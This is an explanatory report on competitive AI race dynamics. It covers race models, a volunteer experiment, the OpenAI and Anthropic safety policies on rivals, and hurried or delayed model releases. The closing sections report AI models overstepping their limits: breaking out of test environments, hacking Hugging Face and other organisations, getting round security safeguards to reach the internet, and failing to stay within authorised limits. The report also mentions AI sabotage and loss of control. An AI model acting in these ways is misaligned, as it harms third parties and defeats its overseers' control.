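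The model contains no safety rules, but the same reasoning can be used to work out the effect of a minimum safety level. The table extends the example with full enmity and a lead of 0.3, and assumes that a leader bound by a rule of its own meets the minimum exactly.

| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 for both teams | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
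| 0.5 for the leader alone | Follower | Just under 0.2 | About 80% |
| 0.8 for the leader alone | Follower | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |

If the minimum applies to both teams, the follower can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and still win. The rule therefore makes the leader much safer than it requires. If the minimum applies only to the leader, the follower wins with any safety level below 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

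A rule for the leader alone isn't always harmful, though. A minimum of 0.3 or less changes nothing, because the leader was already that safe. With any higher minimum, the leader loses. A minimum just above 0.3 is the worst choice, because the follower can then win only by abandoning almost all its precautions. As the minimum rises, the follower can win with less risk, and above 0.6 the chance of disaster is lower than with no rule. The leader could also give up and choose complete safety, which would let the follower win with a safety level of almost 0.7. With full enmity, the leader has no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another, because it gets nothing whenever the follower wins.

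So the model supports the argument from competition when it is used against moderate unilateral restraint, but not when it is used against a common rule. The model also fits the earlier point about premise 3, that a leader can take precautions and stay ahead if they delay it by less than its lead.

The model is very simple. It has one finish line, whereas Askell and colleagues think AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. It also assumes that every precaution slows a company down, so it leaves out safety work that makes a product more useful.

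### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
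|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it won. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety a lot. Full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capabilities are below a certain range.

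Extra teams also raise the risk in this table. The one exception Armstrong and colleagues found is that more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Information can reduce the danger of a race as well as increase it, so it doesn't follow from this that AI companies should be as secretive as possible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states competing to use a powerful and dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. They also note that a state may neglect safety because it overestimates its rival, in which case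 learning the truth would make it more careful. A state may also learn that it is far behind and drop out.

Such overestimates are a real possibility in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments can count planes and missiles but can't count AI capability in the same way, and that existing measurements of it are often imprecise. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead.

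The kind of information also matters. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about capabilities, while Askell and colleagues argue that companies should be open about their intentions and precautions, because a company is more likely to cooperate if it has evidence that its rival will. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can interfere with trust. In practice the two kinds of information overlap, since a published test for dangerous abilities also shows competitors how capable a model is.

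Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind waits until it has caught up. The worrying case is a very hostile rivalry in which the state behind is capable. This qualifies the common assumption that whoever is behind will always take the risk.

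A leader may be able to trade technology for the follower's restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the rewards of being first are high, however, the deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

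Researchers at the think tank RAND modelled the choice of whether to accelerate towards artificial general intelligence or hold back, given the benefits of going first and the risks as each side sees them. They concluded that the incentives would probably keep favouring acceleration, but acknowledged that their model leaves out much of the real competition.

### When regulation could backfire

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the most elaborate case that safety rules can do harm. It models a race with multiple rounds. Developers that ignore safety move *s* times as fast as careful ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and they lose a round's earnings if caught. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some always follow safety rules, others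 never do, and a third group starts safely and then copies the opponent's last move.

The results depend on how far away the finish is. If it is near, the final prize outweighs everything that developers can earn along the way. When rushing makes them 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

| Chance of a setback from always rushing | Better for developers as a group | What spreads through the population |
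|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Rushing | Rushing |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Rushing |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

The boundaries between the zones are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule does harm in the lowest-risk zone, helps in the middle one and makes no difference in the highest-risk one.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result if you ignore the small earnings along the way. If the prize is worth 1, two careful developers share it and get 0.5 each. Two developers that rush also share it, but the model measures gains per round, so reaching the prize 1.5 times as fast makes it worth 1.5 times as much. With a 60% chance of a setback, each expects 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A developer that rushes against a careful one expects 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the careful one gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of a setback is 70%, rushing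 against a careful rival yields 0.45, less than the 0.5 from both being careful, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Rushing still spreads at 70%, because a careful developer gets nothing against one that rushes.

That last assumption strongly affects the result. In the main model, the careful developer gets no prize even if its reckless rival suffers a setback. If it inherited the prize instead, its expected payoff against a rival that rushed would be 0.6 at a 60% risk of a setback, twice what it would get by rushing too. How much a race discourages care therefore depends partly on whether a careful company could still win after a rival's accident.

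When the finish is far off, developers care more about what they earn each round, and losing those earnings makes recklessness less attractive, so careful strategies take over. At low risk, the model's developers can be too careful, and weaker monitoring would leave them better off. Adding more developers enlarges the zones where individual and group interests conflict, in both short and long races. In the short race, the zone where care spreads on its own disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer that rushes.

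The warning about regulation doesn't account for harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average benefit to the developers in the model, even in the versions where all the developers in a race share the setback. Including harm to outsiders would shrink the zone in which rushing is best for everyone. The model is a good reason to ask how dangerous a technology is before regulating it, but it can't show that any existing AI rule is too strict.

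It is also unclear whether frontier developers are in the short race or the long one. They already sell products and could lose customers after an accident, as in the long race, but some of their leaders expect an enormous prize within a few years.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online and paired them, and each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know when it would stop.

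Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

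In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would end with 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both players therefore had a strong common interest in being careful. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could expect about 99 points by choosing Unsafe just once, which would win the whole prize with at most a 10% risk of a setback.

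Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would affect how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

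The rate was higher, at 64%, in the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its differences from the other two groups were statistically significant in direct comparisons, but Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. The groups also differed in makeup, with South Africans accounting for about 69% of players in the 10% group and 23% in the 60% group. The differences in the rate were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

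The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. The analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

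The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Participants who were behind did choose Unsafe more often. In one of the two full regressions, each extra step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe (*p* = 0.048). In the other, which left out the player's first move, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. The results are also hard to interpret because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included many habitual risk-takers. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

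Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies, including one that starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three groups. They designed it after seeing the data, so it is a possible explanation that still needs to be tested on new players.

The experiment also can't show whether competition reduces care, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group who developed the technology alone, or who faced the same risks without a prize for finishing first. And the players' choices couldn't hurt anyone outside the game. People who gamble with a £2 bonus may be more careful when other people's lives are at stake, or less careful if the harm would fall on someone else.

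### Tournaments and simulation games

Older tournament experiments test the effect of competition more directly. Participants compete for a prize that depends on how they perform relative to others. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize the research as showing that people often take more risks when doing so improves their relative position, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner gets a larger share of the prize. The effect varies with the rules, with gender and with whether people won or lost earlier contests.

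This supports the models' assumptions that large prizes encourage risk and that people who expect to lose may gamble. But a tournament player typically risks only their own result. Few of the experiments let people repeatedly take risks to speed up a technology, with each risk adding to the danger. Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment is one of the few with repeated rounds.

Simulation games allow more realistic choices than two-choice experiments. People play the leaders of companies or governments, negotiate with one another and respond to events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from such games. The games can reveal options that a two-choice experiment excludes, such as a merger, a secret project or a treaty that one side breaks. They are poor evidence of how often those things would happen, because the designers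 decide what is possible and the players may do what they think the designers expect. A controlled version would run the same scenario many times and change only how close the rivals were.

### Looking for the same effects in real companies

Every frontier developer has rivals, so knowing that a company has competitors does little to explain why it cut corners. A test based on the race models is to compare the same company when its lead was large and when it was small. If racing reduces care, we would expect the company to test its AI systems for less time, or accept more risk, as its lead shrinks. The best evidence would come from sudden changes in the lead that had nothing to do with safety, such as those caused by a rival's unexpected breakthrough.

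The timing of a release alone may not show why a company made it. A company that releases a model soon after a competitor may be afraid of falling behind, as the experiment's players might have been, or it may have learned from the competitor's release that such models cause less trouble than it had feared. Records from before and after the release could help separate these explanations. They should include the company's own estimate of its rival's progress, since a company responds to the lead it thinks it has, even if outsiders can see that it is wrong.

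The best precautions to examine are those that slow a company down, such as longer tests, computing power set aside for safety research and decisions to withhold a model, because a company under pressure would gain something by cutting them. A company can publish a safety policy without falling behind, so a race gives it little reason to stop doing so.

Finally, a company's response to a rival's restraint would help to show which game they are in. If company A verifies that company B has slowed down and then slows down too, that fits a stag hunt, and better monitoring might be enough to keep both careful. If A instead uses the opportunity to pull ahead, the situation looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, and changing A's behaviour will probably require a penalty or a binding rule. One such episode would not settle the matter, because companies expect to keep competing and might be careful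 now to avoid retaliation later.

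## What do AI companies' safety policies allow when a rival moves first?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntary policies for preventing their models from causing a catastrophe, and both policies take rivals into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its own under four conditions. Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but since February 2026 its firm promises to delay have applied only in certain competitive situations.

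### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest of these provisions is in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

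In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI cited this promise and a cap on its shareholders' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. The promise also never applies while OpenAI believes it is ahead, and the Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge.

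OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026), although the Charter was still on its website in June. Altman had recently written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. On that view, it could be a mistake to help even a careful project finish first. But the promise was meant to prevent a close race at the end, and sharing the technology widely doesn't do that. OpenAI still competes with every other frontier developer, so it has evidently never carried out the promise.

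### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its main policy on severe risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management decides, according to The Decoder.

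When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
3. judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

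The fourth condition should stop two companies from using the clause to undercut each other in turn. If B is careless, A may lower its safeguards until they are only slightly better than B's. B can't then cite A to justify lowering its own, because A is still more careful. But if B's safeguards keep getting worse for other reasons, A may lower its own again each time. The third condition is supposed to limit this, and it depends on what OpenAI's management considers a meaningful increase in risk.

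Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the new version, complained more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs.

In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these developments had made stronger safeguards more urgent. It was therefore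 tightening its practices in response to its own models, but the rewrite could also change the clause about rivals.

### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required higher levels of safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

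Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company now separates the plans it expects to achieve whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

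Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for all developers. Once AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI check them for security threats. It recommends that developers at that stage also make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to do this itself if its rivals don't.

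An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations. The table is based on version 3.4, from July 2026.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
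| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

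A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice its normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely.

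The first commitment resembles the simplest race models, in which the leader uses its lead to work on safety. But neither the first commitment nor the second applies when a competitor is close behind and can't show that its model is safe. People who argue that a company can't risk slowing down have this kind of competitor in mind. In that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It can still choose to delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it postponed training its next model.

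Uncertainty about rivals also has opposite effects under the two companies' policies. OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it lowers its safeguards, so it keeps them if it can't tell. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence it may continue. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations described in its policy applies.

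Anthropic has stricter rules than OpenAI about who must approve a decision that relies on a comparison with rivals. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve the report.

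When the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such a comparison, it must also report:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, it sees in continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic may redact sensitive details. Its board can also change the whole policy after consulting the Trust, but the company must publish the changes by the day they take effect.

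### How much risk does one company add?

Both companies' provisions depend on an argument about marginal risk, the risk one company adds to what others already impose. According to this argument, withholding a model that helps people make weapons protects almost nobody if a rival has already released a similar one.

Whether that is true depends on how the risks combine. As a made-up example, suppose two companies each have a model that, on its own, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

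| | Each model could fail separately | The same attacker could use either model |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies continue | 36% | 20% |
| One stops | 20% | 20% |
| Both stop | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, one company's restraint achieves nothing, because the attacker uses the other company's model. In the middle column, each company's AI might escape control regardless of what happens at the other. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, and one company can cut that by nearly half, to 20%, by stopping.

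The argument therefore applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. Anthropic's policy covers both, including the danger that AI systems will sabotage work inside the companies that use them. A rival's carelessness does not make sabotage at Anthropic less likely. Even for misuse, the argument works only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to get.

The last column also shows how two companies can each use the other as an excuse to continue. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, even though the danger would disappear if both stopped. Small separate risks cause a similar problem. If five companies each add a 5% risk, the total is about 23%, but any one of them can point out that stopping would only reduce the total to about 19%.

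Anthropic agrees that this is a reason for a common rule. It recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

A company can also misjudge its rivals. It can test a competitor's released model, but it usually can't see how the competitor protects the model from theft or monitors it internally, and companies have commercial reasons to keep this private. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had redacted parts of an outside assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. Such redactions may be sensible, but they also give rivals less evidence about how careful Anthropic is. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to assume the worst about its competitors' safeguards.

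Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. But Amodei, in arguing for a race to the top, and thezvi, in objecting to it, both assume that rivals respond to what Anthropic does. If they are right about that, Anthropic can't calculate its marginal risk by treating its rivals' models as fixed.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think version 3.0 of the policy broke the company's commitments. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The criticism is serious because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals might not pause. By its own account, Anthropic made the promise regardless of what its rivals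 did.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, while more careful ones would no longer be able to study safety or make AI serve the public. OpenAI has made the related claim that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

Both points are plausible, but they are stronger arguments against long pauses than short ones, since a company that stops for a few weeks is unlikely to lose its place in safety research. They could also justify continuing at almost any level of risk, as long as a less careful company was close behind. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. It isn't clear how that fits with the policy, because rivals could still continue in that case.

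When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it also wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports and extra approvals help outsiders and the board to question a decision. Changing a promise openly, before it comes due, also has some merit if the company no longer expects to keep it. But Anthropic gave up the promise because of what rivals might do, and conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen".

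### Have the companies used these provisions?

There is no well-known case of OpenAI lowering its safeguards under its clause about rivals. Because the clause requires the company to publicly acknowledge doing so, proper use of it should be easy to spot.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly makes claims about the company's own models, for example that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. A company that can show its own risk is low does not need to point to its rivals.

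That may become harder as models improve. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, Zinner reports. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, had found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

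The announcement doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to delay. The first commitment in its appendix applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and Anthropic did not say in its filing when it expected one. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Such evidence will be hard to get if the leading American companies are as close together as Amodei says. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

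## Have AI companies rushed or held back because of rivals?

AI companies have done both. Press reports and former employees describe launches that Google and OpenAI hurried because of competitors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training and releases, although both acknowledged that slowing down hurt their competitive position. It is hard to tell how much of the haste was due to rivals, because strong demand, new funding and better tools would also have sped the companies up. Several of the delays followed security incidents that would have alarmed even a company with no competitors.

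### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding in early July, so the count stops in mid-2026.

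These figures count models, and a company's new model often beats its own previous one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out between December 2025 and April 2026, each scored higher than the one before. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since GPT-4, or roughly once every three months since Claude 3 Opus.

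OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are roughly level, and many of the leads between them are too small to mean much. In February 2026, they released models that scored 155.9, 155.6 and 155.1 respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Epoch's uncertainty range for each runs from about 158 to about 170.

In the simplest models of a race, a leader with a hostile rival this close would abandon nearly all its precautions. But the index mostly covers AI systems that companies have already released. A company deciding how long to test its next system also cares about what its rivals are about to release, which it mostly has to guess.

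### Launches that companies hurried

The best-documented case is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. In December, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff the company could damage its reputation by moving too fast. By January they had changed course. According to an internal presentation described by The New York Times, Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, and a proposed "green lane" would speed up approvals.

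Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that the manager in charge of AI reviews had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experiment.

The best test of the race models would be a sudden change in a company's position that had nothing to do with safety, and this case comes close. Google's technology can't have become much safer in seven weeks, so ChatGPT is the most likely reason its managers changed their minds. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, and Google may have been responding partly to that discovery as well as to the fear of losing to OpenAI.

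OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o is easier to link to a rival. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and safety staff worked 20-hour days. The Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed the safety tests into a single week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. Customer demand doesn't explain the date well, because few customers would have cared whether the model came out just before Google's conference or a week after it.

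In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months in the past. The paper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible, since software can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation doesn't help much with problems that people find only after using a model for a long time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

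Companies have also released models before publishing the usual safety documents:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, and said that it didn't need one because the model wasn't at the frontier.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document in August.

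These three cases are weaker evidence of haste. A document may be late because the company tested the model late, or just because it was slow to write up the results, and none of the cases is clearly linked to a particular competitor.

Some former employees have publicly criticised OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led a team there working on how to control future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate subcommittee that September that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. Both had seen the company from inside, but Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and neither statement shows how much of this behaviour was due to rivals rather than an ordinary wish to sell products. People who leave in protest are also more likely to speak up than those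 who thought the safety testing was adequate.

### What release dates show

Release dates are easier to find than testing times and don't depend on anyone's memory. The table shows the number of days between successive models, calculated from Epoch AI's data.

| Company | Models | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 (August 2025 to April 2026) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 |
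| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 (May 2025 to May 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |

Both companies released models more often towards the end of the period, but they didn't necessarily spend less time testing each one, since they can test one model while they train the next. The Decoder also points out that the jumps in capability between leading models have become smaller and more frequent. A small update may reasonably need less new testing than a model like GPT-4, which was far ahead of anything before it, although several small updates can add up to a large one.

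OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. This may have been a coincidence, or one company may have moved its launch to match the other's. A company can only move its launch this way when its model is almost ready, so even if the match was deliberate, the company might have skipped no more than the last few days of checks.

AI companies may also have sped up because their tools improved. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with such tools would probably have sped up even if its rivals had made no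 progress.

### Companies that held back

Anthropic has the longest record of delays. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the company had finished its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests, partly because it feared setting off a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that rivals were hurrying out their own models at the time and that Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, they decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Competitive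 pressure therefore didn't prevent a week's delay, but the case can't show whether Anthropic would have accepted a delay of several months, because the test results didn't require one.

It did accept a longer delay in 2026, when it held back Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software on its own, from February to June. Meanwhile, selected partners used the model to find and fix bugs. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos came out. If Mythos found many of those flaws, which seems likely but isn't proven, the delay gave software companies time to fix them before anyone else could use the model to look for them.

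OpenAI's pauses began after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. Axios reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training.

OpenAI gave details of the pause in August. It stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said that security work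 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 11 September, it had still launched Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had helped prompt the pause.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training again that month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A model that exceeds its limits is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back.

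Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. He said Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its models, and better evidence that they behave as intended, before it began pretraining the next one. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than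 100 other employees were following them.

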